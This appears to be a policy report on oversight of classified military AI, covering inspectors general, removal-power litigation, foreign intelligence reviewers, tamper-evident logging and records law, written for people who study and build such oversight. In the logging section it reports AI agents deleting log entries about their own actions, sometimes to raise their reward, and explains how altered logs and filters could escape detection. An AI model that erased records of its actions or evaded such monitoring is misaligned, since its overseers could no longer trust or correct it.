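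At least some of the November 2024 evaluation's recommendations were still open 19 months later. On 29 June 2026 the DoW Office of Inspector General began checking whether the department had carried out unfinished AI recommendations from five earlier reports, including the ones on Maven and the digital and AI office. The office's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists the other three as another classified report, a 2023 evaluation of how defence intelligence agencies use language technology, and two reports on quantum technologies.

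The inspectors plan to conduct the June review at four offices, none of them a combat command, though they may add others. Examining the school strike is not one of the review's aims. The department must provide a knowledgeable official and a senior one as contacts. The inspector general may well have started an investigation of the strike or the ship since the senators' request, but no public announcement of one is known.

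The Justice Department's inspector general audited AI at the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in December 2024, as Congress had required by law. Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns* reports that commercial software often contained AI features the vendor had not disclosed. FBI staff could therefore use AI without knowing it and without approval from the bureau's AI ethics council. Cases awaiting the council's review in 2024 had been pending for an average of 170 days. The DEA's only AI tool came from outside the agency.

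The auditors also heard that many people with the right technical skills fail the background checks. Inspectors have to hire from the same small group to get staff who can understand a model's logs and are allowed to read them.

The most critical finding about generative AI concerned the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its inspector general reported that the department gave clinical staff chat tools without proper oversight, which created risks for patients and left it with little ability to monitor errors, according to FedScoop. Inspectors did the study between October 2025 and February 2026. Their report is public, while far fewer people can read the evaluation of Maven.

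### The inspectors Trump fired

Storch said in November 2024 that the office expected to continue its oversight of AI. President Trump fired him less than ten weeks later.

On 24 January 2025, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their devices, network accounts and building access. Storch and seven others sued in February.

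A president may remove an inspector general, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", as Law & Crime reported. Congress tightened the rule in 2022, after Trump dismissed inspectors in his first term with little reason beyond lost confidence. Trump gave Congress no notice before dismissing the eight inspectors general whom a federal judge later refused to reinstate. The White House called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and the Justice Department argued that the notice rule did not limit the removal power because the two were in separate sentences "with no grammatical connection between them", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*.

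In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate anyone. Trump could have sent the notice the next day and removed the same people a month later. Reyes therefore called the failure "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). She postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's removal powers in another case.

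The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, and in July Reyes set dates for the next round of arguments. Any remedy the inspectors win now will probably be money.

CBS News reported that by September 2025 Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies and the Senate had confirmed one, at Veterans Affairs. The study of hospital chat tools came after that confirmation. The office found that the department had followed the administration's push to reduce oversight, so the president's choice of a new inspector didn't prevent criticism of his policy. This is only one case, though, and hospital chat tools are a much less dangerous subject for an inspector than a strike on a school.

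### The civil liberties board and Trump v. Slaughter

Trump also removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The board has five seats and reviews counterterrorism programmes. The privacy group EPIC (2025) pointed out that it cannot do its full work without three active members. Its staff have still published reports, including the 2026 report on FBI searches.

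Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law that created the board gives members six-year terms but does not expressly forbid the president to fire them, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) noted. Judge Reggie Walton, who had restricted the NSA's telephone programme in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that the law implicitly protected members from being fired. He reasoned that Congress had designed a nonpartisan board of experts, and that unlimited power to fire its members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

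Three appeals judges suspended Walton's ruling on 1 July. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), they reasoned that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit removal, and that courts infer a limit only for bodies that decide cases. The board only analyses and advises. The judges accepted that the removals might leave the board without a quorum, but the Supreme Court had let other removals stand despite similar warnings.

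The appeals court then paused the case to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The law let the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, and Trump had fired Slaughter without claiming any of these.

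On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this protection was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so the president must be free to dismiss anyone who uses part of it. The commission issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, all of which the majority considered executive power. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed independent commissions for 91 years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, predicted "chaos" over what the majority had left undecided.

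The civil liberties board does none of the things that made the trade commission executive, so LeBlanc and Felten can argue that the ruling doesn't cover a body with no power over anyone. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", though the examples were courts and the Federal Reserve. But even if they're right, they must still show that Congress protected them from removal in a law that doesn't mention it, and *Slaughter* doesn't help them show this.

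The case was active again by November. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) urged the appeals court to side with the members. Four days later, a panel heard arguments about removals from two little-known boards, according to Birle (2026) in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*. This board was probably one of them. A win for the members might not restore a quorum. Felten could have stayed until January 2026 at the latest, while LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, according to Walton's order (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

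### A civil liberties board for AI

Before the firings, Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposed the board as the model for an AI reviewer. Congress would either expand the board or create a similar body, with authority over every AI system used for national security.

The case for the model rests on the board's access to information. The board can see classified documents and question staff at any federal agency, and it can ask the attorney general to subpoena outsiders such as vendors. In its reports, the board does not complain of being refused information. Its work on the NSA's telephone records also gave the public a great deal of information about how that programme operated and whether it was effective. The new body would have the right to training data, test results and the AI models themselves. Each agency would name a senior official to tell the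 body about every existing or planned system, so reviewers wouldn't depend on leaks to learn of them.

The body could recommend that an agency stop using a system, but could not order it.

*An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* describes the board's weaknesses. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of whom was identified as a technologist, and a yearly budget of $12.3 million. The Justice Department's inspector general had $149 million to oversee one department. All the board's members except the chair work part time, and only one had ever served a full six-year term. Between 2007 and the proposal, the board published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups, a pace far too slow for AI models that the Pentagon replaces within months.

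The board's remit would also have to change, because it is limited to counterterrorism, which would probably exclude the school, the ship and the raid in Venezuela. Its members are experts in privacy and civil liberties, and none of those cases was mainly about privacy. A reviewer of AI targeting would also need people who know how a military command picks targets.

The firings greatly strengthened Walton's objection that members whom a president can fire at will are not independent of the president. A member may soften a report to keep the job, or be fired before finishing it. The board was still useful for years, although the law never protected its members from being fired, because presidents chose not to fire them. But a president with something to hide has the most reason to fire members, and that is when their review is most needed.

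Congress could write explicit protection against removal into a new law. That would answer the appeals court's objection to the old law, and the protection might survive *Slaughter* if the board were purely advisory. It would be much harder to defend if the board could also order the Pentagon to stop using a model, since giving orders to the military looks a lot like executive power. After *Slaughter*, a reviewer inside the U.S. executive branch can perhaps have members protected from removal or the power to give orders, but probably not both.

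The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with procedural rules, such as requiring a minimum number of members before an agency can act. This works for a regulator, because a president who fires the opposition's members then cannot use the agency. But a president could block a watchdog's reports by firing enough members to break the quorum, as happened to the civil liberties board. Congress would do better to let an AI reviewer's staff keep investigating and reporting to it while seats are empty. Congress could also put the reviewer in the legislative branch, where the president could not remove its members, but the reviewer might then meet the same refusals over intelligence as the GAO.

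### The Privacy Shield Ombudsperson

Europe's highest court considered the same two weaknesses, insecure tenure and advice that binds nobody, in a case about an American ombudsman.

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that protect it poorly. In 2016 the European Commission approved Privacy Shield, which let American companies receive Europeans' data. Because US intelligence agencies might collect that data, the State Department created an Ombudsperson, a post held by an under secretary of state, to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Ombudsperson would tell complainants only that the agencies had complied with US law or had corrected a violation, not whether they had been under surveillance.

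The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had challenged data transfers by Facebook. In *Schrems II*, decided on 16 July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Privacy Shield. One reason was that US surveillance law lacked sufficient limits. Another was that the Ombudsperson was part of the State Department, was appointed by the secretary of state and had no particular protection against dismissal. The judges also found no indication that the Ombudsperson could bind the intelligence agencies. The US government had promised that agencies would correct violations the Ombudsperson found, but the court wanted legal safeguards that a complainant could rely on.

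President Biden replaced the Ombudsperson by executive order in October 2022. Complaints now go first to a civil liberties officer in the office of the director of national intelligence. A complainant can appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges are lawyers from outside the government. A special advocate argues the complainant's side. The court's decisions bind the intelligence agencies, and the attorney general may remove its judges only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. The European Commission approved the arrangement in July 2023.

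This formally fixed both faults. But the review court is part of the executive branch, and a president could abolish it by revoking the order. The order also asked the civil liberties board to review the complaints process every year. A coalition letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) warned that the firings made the arrangement more likely to fail in European courts. The arrangement survived a first challenge in September 2025, when the EU's General Court rejected a case brought by the French politician Philippe Latombe. The judges considered the facts as they stood in 2023, before the firings. Latombe appealed.

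The replacement is a much better model for AI oversight than the Ombudsperson was, because it has access to secret files and its decisions are binding. But it still depends on complaints. A European who suspects surveillance can file one, but the owner of the grain truck would not know that an AI model had been involved. A reviewer of classified AI therefore has to be able to open a case without a complaint.

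### Reviewers abroad

In several democracies, outside reviewers of the intelligence services have powers that no American inspector general or board has. The table compares them with their American counterparts.

| Body | What it can read | Who can remove its members | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Any department record, unless the secretary blocks the inquiry | The president, after notice to Congress | Nothing |
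| Government Accountability Office | Most agency records, but little core intelligence | Congress | Nothing |
| US civil liberties board | Counterterrorism records of any agency | The president, unless the courts decide otherwise | Nothing |
| Dutch approval commission (TIB) | Ministers' requests to use intrusive powers | The government, on grounds fixed by law | Can stop the use before it begins |
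| Dutch oversight committee (CTIVD) | The services' own files and systems | The government, on grounds fixed by law | Can end some operations and have data deleted |
| Norway's EOS Committee | The services' own files and systems, with limits for the most sensitive material | Parliament | Nothing itself, but can ask a court to stop some bulk collection |
| UK judicial commissioners | Warrant applications; inspectors also examine the agencies' records | Parliament, or the prime minister on narrow grounds | Can refuse a warrant |
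| Canada's review agency (NSIRA) | Everything except cabinet confidences | The government, for cause | Nothing |

In the Netherlands, a minister who approves hacking or bulk interception by the intelligence services must send the approval to the TIB, a body made up mostly of former judges. If the TIB finds it unlawful, the approval lapses. The CTIVD reviews what the services do afterwards. In 2022 it ruled on a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets they had kept too long. The services had complained that prior approval was too rigid for fast-moving targets. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 moved some of the checking for cyber operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can order an operation to stop while it is running. The law also lets the services appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

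That compromise is relevant to AI. A commission of judges could not have approved the first day's targets in Iran one by one, but it could have approved the use of a model for a type of target and kept the power to withdraw that approval if it found too many errors in the logs.

Norway's EOS Committee relies on inspection. Parliament elects its seven members, who may not be sitting legislators. They visit the intelligence and security services and search the computer systems themselves, so officials don't choose which files the members see. The committee's opinions are not binding, but it reports to parliament. Under a 2020 law, it can also ask the Oslo District Court to stop unlawful bulk collection of communications.

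Britain has what officials call a "double lock" on surveillance warrants. A minister signs the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is or has been a senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. In an urgent case the agency can start surveillance before approval, but the commissioner must decide within three working days. Judges who see only the agency's side may approve nearly everything, though an agency that expects a judge to read its application may also write it more carefully.

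In Canada, a retired judge, the Intelligence Commissioner, must approve certain ministerial authorisations before they take effect, while NSIRA can review any national security activity in any department, including the military's. Unlike an American defense secretary, who can stop an inspector general's review, a Canadian minister cannot stop one by NSIRA. Although NSIRA has a legal right to read everything, it has complained of slow and indirect access to records at Canada's signals intelligence agency.

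These bodies have published little about AI. The CTIVD reported in 2022 on tools that automatically gather and combine information from public sources, and found that the legal safeguards did not match how intrusive the tools could be. NSIRA has announced a review of how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI. No published review by the foreign bodies is known to cover a language model on a classified military network.

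Their binding powers are also narrower than American reformers might want. The Dutch, British and Canadian approvals cover the collection of information, mainly because it intrudes on privacy, but not the choice of military targets. A similar commission in Washington might have stopped the interception of messages about the Chinese ship, but it would have had no say over whether armed personnel boarded it.

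## What logs can show a reviewer

Norway's EOS Committee can search an intelligence service's computers itself, but it will find only what those computers recorded. Engineers decide what a language model system will record before analysts start using it, and they often design the logs for their own use. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual developer's log as loosely structured text for finding bugs, with no guarantee that it is complete or unaltered. A reviewer needs records it can use to settle disputes with the people who used the system.

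### What a useful log holds

The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo is a good test of what a log should contain. Nobody has published the log. The table lists what a reviewer might not be able to find out if a particular item were missing from the log.

| Item in the log | What a reviewer might not learn without it |
|---|---|
| User | Whether one analyst made this kind of error or many did |
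| Time | Whether the analyst consulted the chatbot before or after reaching a conclusion |
| Model version | Whether the faulty model is still in use |
| System instructions (standing text that the operator puts before every conversation) | Whether the operator had told the model to give firm answers on thin evidence |
| Prompt | Whether the analyst asked what the cargo was, or asked for signs that it was nuclear |
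| Retrieved data (documents that software fetches for the model) | Whether the intercepts were wrong or the model misread them |
| Output | Whether the model expressed doubts that the analyst left out |
| Tool actions (searches, messages or commands that the model carries out) | Whether the model searched other databases or sent its answer to anyone |
| Human decision | Who relied on the answer, and what they checked first |

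The model version is easy to overlook and hard to recover later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which version was in use that day, what instructions and settings it had, and who had approved them. According to the paper, investigators in many real deployments would have to piece this together from engineers' tools, configuration files and emails.

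The Pentagon replaced Claude during 2026, so a reviewer who wants to rerun an analyst's question from March may find that the department no longer has the model that answered it. Even with the same model, a single rerun proves little, because many systems vary their answers to the same question.

*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) used a simulation to estimate how often an organisation could diagnose a failure in a model it did not own. The success rate was zero without logs of inputs and outputs, 37% with partial logs and 79% with complete ones, which still left about a fifth of failures unexplained. The incidents were synthetic, so the exact percentages mean little for the Pentagon. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but this text may not reveal what drove the output.

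### The decision that followed

Logs probably omit the human decision more often than any other item, because people tend to make it outside the model's program. An officer may approve a strike by telephone or in a separate program, so the model's log ends with its answer. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system for checking compliance with the European Union's AI Act, checks whether logs record the AI system, time, input, output, operator and risk warnings, but not whether they record what anyone did next.

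Without that last step, a reviewer can count a model's errors but can't tell how many of them people caught. In a second scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a hospital system's AI drafts doctors' notes, and patients then miss follow-up care. Investigators need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with few changes.

The same figure would be valuable for targeting. If a model proposes 1,000 targets, officers approve 995, and later checks find that 50 of the proposals were wrong, the officers caught at most five of those 50. A department that relies on human review to make AI targeting safe would have trouble explaining that result.

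A recorded approval can also fall short of the approval a firm requires. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with software tools, emails a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. The agent's log records the click, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no approval for sending that document to that recipient. The log shows that someone confirmed something, but not that the email had the approval the firm's policy required.

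An officer's click to approve a target list raises the same problem. It could mean that the officer examined each target or only that the list looked reasonable. A good record would tie the approval to exact coordinates and to the evidence on the officer's screen. It still would not show what the officer understood, which Zhao says no log can capture, so a reviewer has to ask the officer.

Zhao also proposes a way to test general statements, such as Rob Wittman's assurance that a human always decides whether to use a weapon. Before reading any records, the reviewer specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the Iran war, the reviewer could check every weapon fired in March against the command's approvals.

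A committee with records of only some strikes might be able to disprove Wittman's claim. One strike without an approval would contradict it, provided that the approval records for that period were complete. Confirming the claim would take evidence about every strike. If an hour of approvals had disappeared, the reviewer could not be certain whether the strikes that depended on them had been approved.

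### How a hash chain exposes changes

Engineers can make it hard to change a log secretly. They usually start with a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a code under SHA-256, a common hash function.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log for AI agents that links its entries with such codes. In the farmyard case, a similar log would work like this:

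1. The analyst asks about the photograph. The software writes entry 1 and calculates its hash.
2. The model answers. The software writes entry 2, includes the hash of entry 1, and calculates a new hash from both.
3. The analyst nominates the truck. Entry 3 includes the hash of entry 2, and so on.
4. A month later, someone edits entry 2 so that the model appears to have expressed doubt. Entry 2 now has a different hash, which does not match the one in entry 3.
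5. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the mismatch.

Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain. But an administrator who controls the whole log can edit entry 2 and recalculate every hash after it, and the checking program will then find nothing wrong.

The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outsider regularly, for example every hour. If someone then alters an earlier record and recalculates the chain, it will no longer contain the hash that the outsider holds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator alone controls the log.

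Giving an inspector general or a congressional committee an hourly hash of the logs would take little storage and reveal almost nothing about their contents. A SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long, and nobody could work out the intercepts or targets from it. A year of hourly hashes would fit in a small file, although the Pentagon might still insist on classifying it.

The outside hash has limits. An administrator can rewrite the past hour's entries before the next hash goes out. A mismatch proves that the log has changed, but restoring the original requires a full second copy. If someone entered false information in the first place, the chain will preserve it.

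### Events that nobody logged

If an analyst asks four questions and the software records only three, the log will contain entries 1, 2 and 3, correctly linked. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that an entry the software never wrote leaves no gap in the chain. The FBI's filtering tool had a similar effect, because auditors could not find searches that nobody had tracked.

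A log can be missing records even when nobody has hidden anything. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many records one log design lost when several programs wrote to the log at once. The design lost 9.66% of records with two programs and 31.32% with eight, and gave no warning. A better design could avoid much of this loss, but a reviewer who saw only the finished log would have no reason to suspect a problem. AI agents have also deleted entries about their own actions, according to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, sometimes because a user asked and sometimes because it raised their reward.

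One solution is to block any action until its record is safely stored. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies this approach for agents that send messages or query databases. But a fault in the log can then stop the whole system. That seems acceptable for an analyst drafting a report, who can wait or work without the model. A commander under missile attack could reasonably want the system to keep running and accept a gap in the log.

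Reviewers can also compare the AI system's log with a record that the system does not write. In Zhao's email example, every message leaves through a mail gateway with its own log, so an email missing from the AI log would still appear in the gateway's. The military equivalents might be the database of published intelligence reports and the record of weapons fired. But a strike that people planned without AI would also be missing from the AI log, so the comparison works only if officers must state, for every strike, whether they used a model.

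If several incomplete logs exist, statisticians can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose one log has 900 actions, another has 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log then contains 80% of the actions in the first. If its 800 actions are also 80% of all actions, the total is 1,000. The two logs together contain 980, so about 20 are missing from both.

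The estimate depends on the logs failing independently. If a tool connects to neither log, both miss its actions and the estimate will be too low. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* reports that the estimated range was right in only 10 of 277 test runs when it relied on two ordinary system logs. The method needed a record of what had changed by the time the agent finished. This is another reason for a reviewer of military AI to start from the reports and strikes.

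None of these checks would be likely to find a question that an analyst typed into a chatbot on a personal phone.

### Finding abuse among millions of prompts

Even with a complete and unaltered log, a reviewer has to find the entries that matter. If 300 of the 30 million prompts in a log were abusive, such as an analyst's searches for a former partner's messages, the reviewer would be looking for one prompt in every 100,000.

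A reviewer who reads 10,000 prompts at random has about a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one of the 300 abusive prompts. Each prompt has a 99.999% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 10,000 are harmless is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90.5%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one abusive prompt, the reviewer must read about 300,000. At two minutes each, that would take one full-time reader 10,000 hours, or about five years, and would turn up three abusive prompts on average.

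A filter is much more efficient than random sampling. Suppose a program flags 99% of the abusive prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will produce about 297 true flags and 30,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 100 will be right. A reviewer could still read all the flags in about 1,000 hours, a tenth of the time needed for the random sample, and would find almost a hundred times as much abuse.

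The 99% catch rate is the weak point. Nobody can measure a filter's catch rate without knowing about the abuse it missed, and analysts who learn what triggers the filter can reword their prompts. If it caught only half of the abusive prompts, 150 would remain unflagged. Even a random sample of 300,000 unflagged prompts would have roughly a one-in-five chance of missing all of them.

Many kinds of error would also take longer than two minutes per prompt to check. A reviewer can recognise a search for a former partner almost at once, but has to read the intercepts to judge whether a ship carried nuclear parts. If each flag took an hour, the 30,000 false ones alone would take one reviewer 15 years.

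A reviewer looking for serious mistakes can do better by starting with the consequences. US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. At an hour for each target, a team of six could review them all in about a month. The team might have found the strike on the school, though it would not find private snooping this way.

The Pentagon's own total is larger than the one in the example. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported "tens of millions of prompts" in five months, and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) put the total at more than 57 million by late May. Users had also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents. An agent can take many actions after a single prompt, so a full log would have many more than 57 million entries.

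These figures cover only GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. In July, Warren complained that the department cited only the amount of use as evidence of success.

### When AI use creates a record

By the time a reviewer arrives, the agency may have already deleted the log, perhaps legally. Agencies must keep federal records until an approved schedule allows them to destroy the records. But in August, the National Archives told agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) that using AI does not by itself create a federal record.

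Each agency decides for itself whether a prompt or an answer is a record, based on what people do with it. According to the National Archives, the factors include whether the agency relied on the material in a decision, used it for official business, circulated it or put it into an agency system. An answer that an employee never uses is probably not a record.

Audit trails, the memo's term for logs of queries and results, are not necessarily records, even when they cover everything an agency's employees do with an AI system. A trail becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. This is a problem for reviewers because the trail may no longer exist when an investigation begins.

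For example, this rule might not protect the log of an analyst's search for a former partner. Nobody relied on the answer for official business, so the log would probably not be a record until the security office noticed the search. However, the memo covers only the Federal Records Act, and security rules may require agencies to keep some logs anyway.

Agencies may also keep some records only briefly. They can destroy a "transitory" record, one they need for less than 180 days, as soon as they no longer need it. They can destroy an "intermediary" record, one they use to create a later record, once the later one exists. In the ship case, the chatbot's answer was probably a record because an analyst relied on it. But the analyst used it to write an intelligence report, so the agency might call it intermediary and delete it once the report was finished, leaving the false report as the surviving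 record.

A rule to keep everything, including idle questions, would overwhelm archivists and might discourage employees from using a model to test ideas. Even so, King County, in Washington state, treats both prompts and results as public records if they relate to county business. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to decide according to risk which outputs to keep, along with their prompts and sources. A similar test in the United States would presumably give a targeting log much higher priority than a draft email.

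The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, though it exempts military uses. Six months would have been too short for the Minab strike, because a log from 28 February could have been deleted at the end of August, about three weeks before Warner, Reed and Coons asked inspectors general to investigate. The military's own inquiry had presumably preserved the log by then, but many mistakes do not lead to an inquiry within six months.

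### The president's chatbot sessions

Trump's reported session with Grok would come under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, since the Federal Records Act has never applied to the president's own records. The 1978 act gives the United States ownership of the records that presidents and their staff create in their official duties. It excludes purely private material. Trump's questions about his legacy might count as private, but the one about how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture looks official, as Raskin and Garcia argued in their letter.

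On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and said that the president need not comply with it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), the office found that the Constitution gives Congress no power to regulate a president's records. The Supreme Court upheld a similar law for Richard Nixon's papers and tapes in 1977, but the office reads that decision narrowly and also considers it wrong.

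The Congressional Research Service sets out two counterarguments. The 1977 decision explicitly recognised that Congress has such a power. The Constitution also lets Congress make rules for federal property, which the office's opinion does not address. The property argument is plausible but a little circular, since presidential records are federal property only because of the 1978 law.

On 20 May, Judge John Bates ruled that the White House must continue to comply with the Presidential Records Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). *Trump and the Presidential Records Act* (2026), by American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, lists the White House Office, the National Security Council, the U.S. DOGE Service and the president's advisers as bound by the order. It does not list the president, which could matter if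 Trump typed the questions to Grok. In October, the appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer to name a limit on a president's control of work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

Even if the law survives, it gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records, and the public must wait at least five years after the president leaves office to see them. For now, the law can only stop the White House from destroying the record of the session.

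### Contracts that forbid vendors to keep data

Under a zero-retention contract, a vendor must not keep customers' prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that government AI contracts often require this, though it does not quote one. The Pentagon has not published its full agreements for classified networks, so outsiders cannot check how many of them require zero retention.

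Agencies have a sound reason to want such a clause, because every copy on a contractor's machine is another one a spy could steal. The clause still lets an agency keep its own log, but it removes the independent copy that a reviewer could check that log against. A vendor that has kept no records cannot help a committee, even if it is as willing as AT&T was in 1976.

On some classified networks, the vendor may never see the data. In an April letter to their chief executive, more than 580 Google employees gave this as a reason to refuse classified military work, The Next Web reported in *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

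A vendor or cloud host could still number each request without keeping its contents, provided all requests pass through one point. If the count reached 10,000 in a week but the agency's log held only 9,400 requests, the reviewer would know that 600 were missing, without anyone outside the agency having read them. The host could also keep a hash of each exchange to expose later changes. A zero-retention contract would permit this only if it doesn't treat counts and hashes as retained data.

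### The danger of gathering logs in one place

A central log of classified AI use would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Agencies divide secrets into compartments so that one spy or careless employee cannot expose them all. If analysts from 50 compartments use the same model and their prompts are stored in one log, anyone who breaks into the log could read material from all 50. The prompts alone would reveal what American analysts were worried about and what they did not know.

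One remedy is to let reviewers read the log at the agency. A reading room limits copying and lets them see complete entries, including the images or intercepts that an answer was based on. But reading is slow, and the agency may control the computers, as the CIA did during the Senate's inquiry. Reviewers would be safer if they administered the computers themselves and had the right to take away notes.

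The agency can also remove the most sensitive details and send the rest. Doing this for millions of entries would require software. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a related effort. An October memo ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. The Air Force had described the current manual process as slow, error-prone and likely to overclassify.

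Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such mistakes but might also misclassify information faster. He also warned that an adversary can piece together a secret from many separate releases. This risk is particularly relevant to logs, because a thousand harmless entries can together reveal a unit's routine. But removing too much could hide the mistake the reviewer is looking for.

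Hashes can at least show that redaction has not changed anything else. In the aiAuthZ design, the chain covers a hash of each message instead of the message. An agency can therefore destroy the message, and the chain will still show that the event took place, when it happened, and what the result was. That would partly offset the ability of an office under review to erase its readable logs by destroying a key.

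Automated queries reveal the least. The reviewer submits a question, such as how many targets officers approved within two minutes of the model's answer, and receives only a number. The same query can run in every compartment without anyone combining the logs. However, the reviewer has to know what to ask. A query about approval times would not have shown that Maven was using an old record of a school. Narrow queries can also leak information, because subtracting a command's total without one secret unit from its full total gives that unit's figure.

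The best arrangement for a congressional committee is probably for each compartment to keep its own log and for the committee's staff to run queries across all of them, then read the complete entries on site for a sample they choose. If the committee also held the hourly hashes, its staff could check that nobody had altered the logs before the visit.

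## Who can stop a classified AI system

If committee staff found a series of bad targets in a model's logs, they would still need someone to stop the model. The best public evidence on who could do that comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, in which both sides had to tell judges what a vendor can do to a model already on a classified network.

### The supposed veto

When Hegseth announced the blacklisting on 27 February, he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Emil Michael warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude, or change its behaviour, during an operation. Judge Rita Lin quotes both statements in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls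 the 'whoa moment'* that the Pentagon had also realised how much it depended on Claude.

Part of the fear goes back to a conversation about missiles in early December. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei outraged Michael with his answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States that Claude could help to stop. Michael later told the court that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the company's two limits. This was probably the same exchange. An officer who skipped the call would have broken the contract, but Claude would have kept running.

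Anthropic answered the accusation in two filings. In a March declaration, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads its government business, said the company loses all access once a contractor installs Claude on an isolated government network. According to AIChief, he also denied that there was any remote kill switch, backdoor or means of pushing unauthorised updates, and dismissed the "operational veto" as fictional. Anthropic made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit on 22 April in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic also said it had no visibility into a deployed model, and Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reported that the company said it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks.

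The government did not rebut this evidence in California. Lin found that an installed Claude model does not change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the Pentagon's prompts. Engineers have to train a replacement rather than patch the model like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it for operations. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits on surveillance and weapons. By the summer the government had backed away from the backdoor theory and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

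Lin's order also describes a monitor in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. The monitor records a risk score for prompts but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. If the agency or its contractors keep the scores, a reviewer could use them to decide which prompts to read first.

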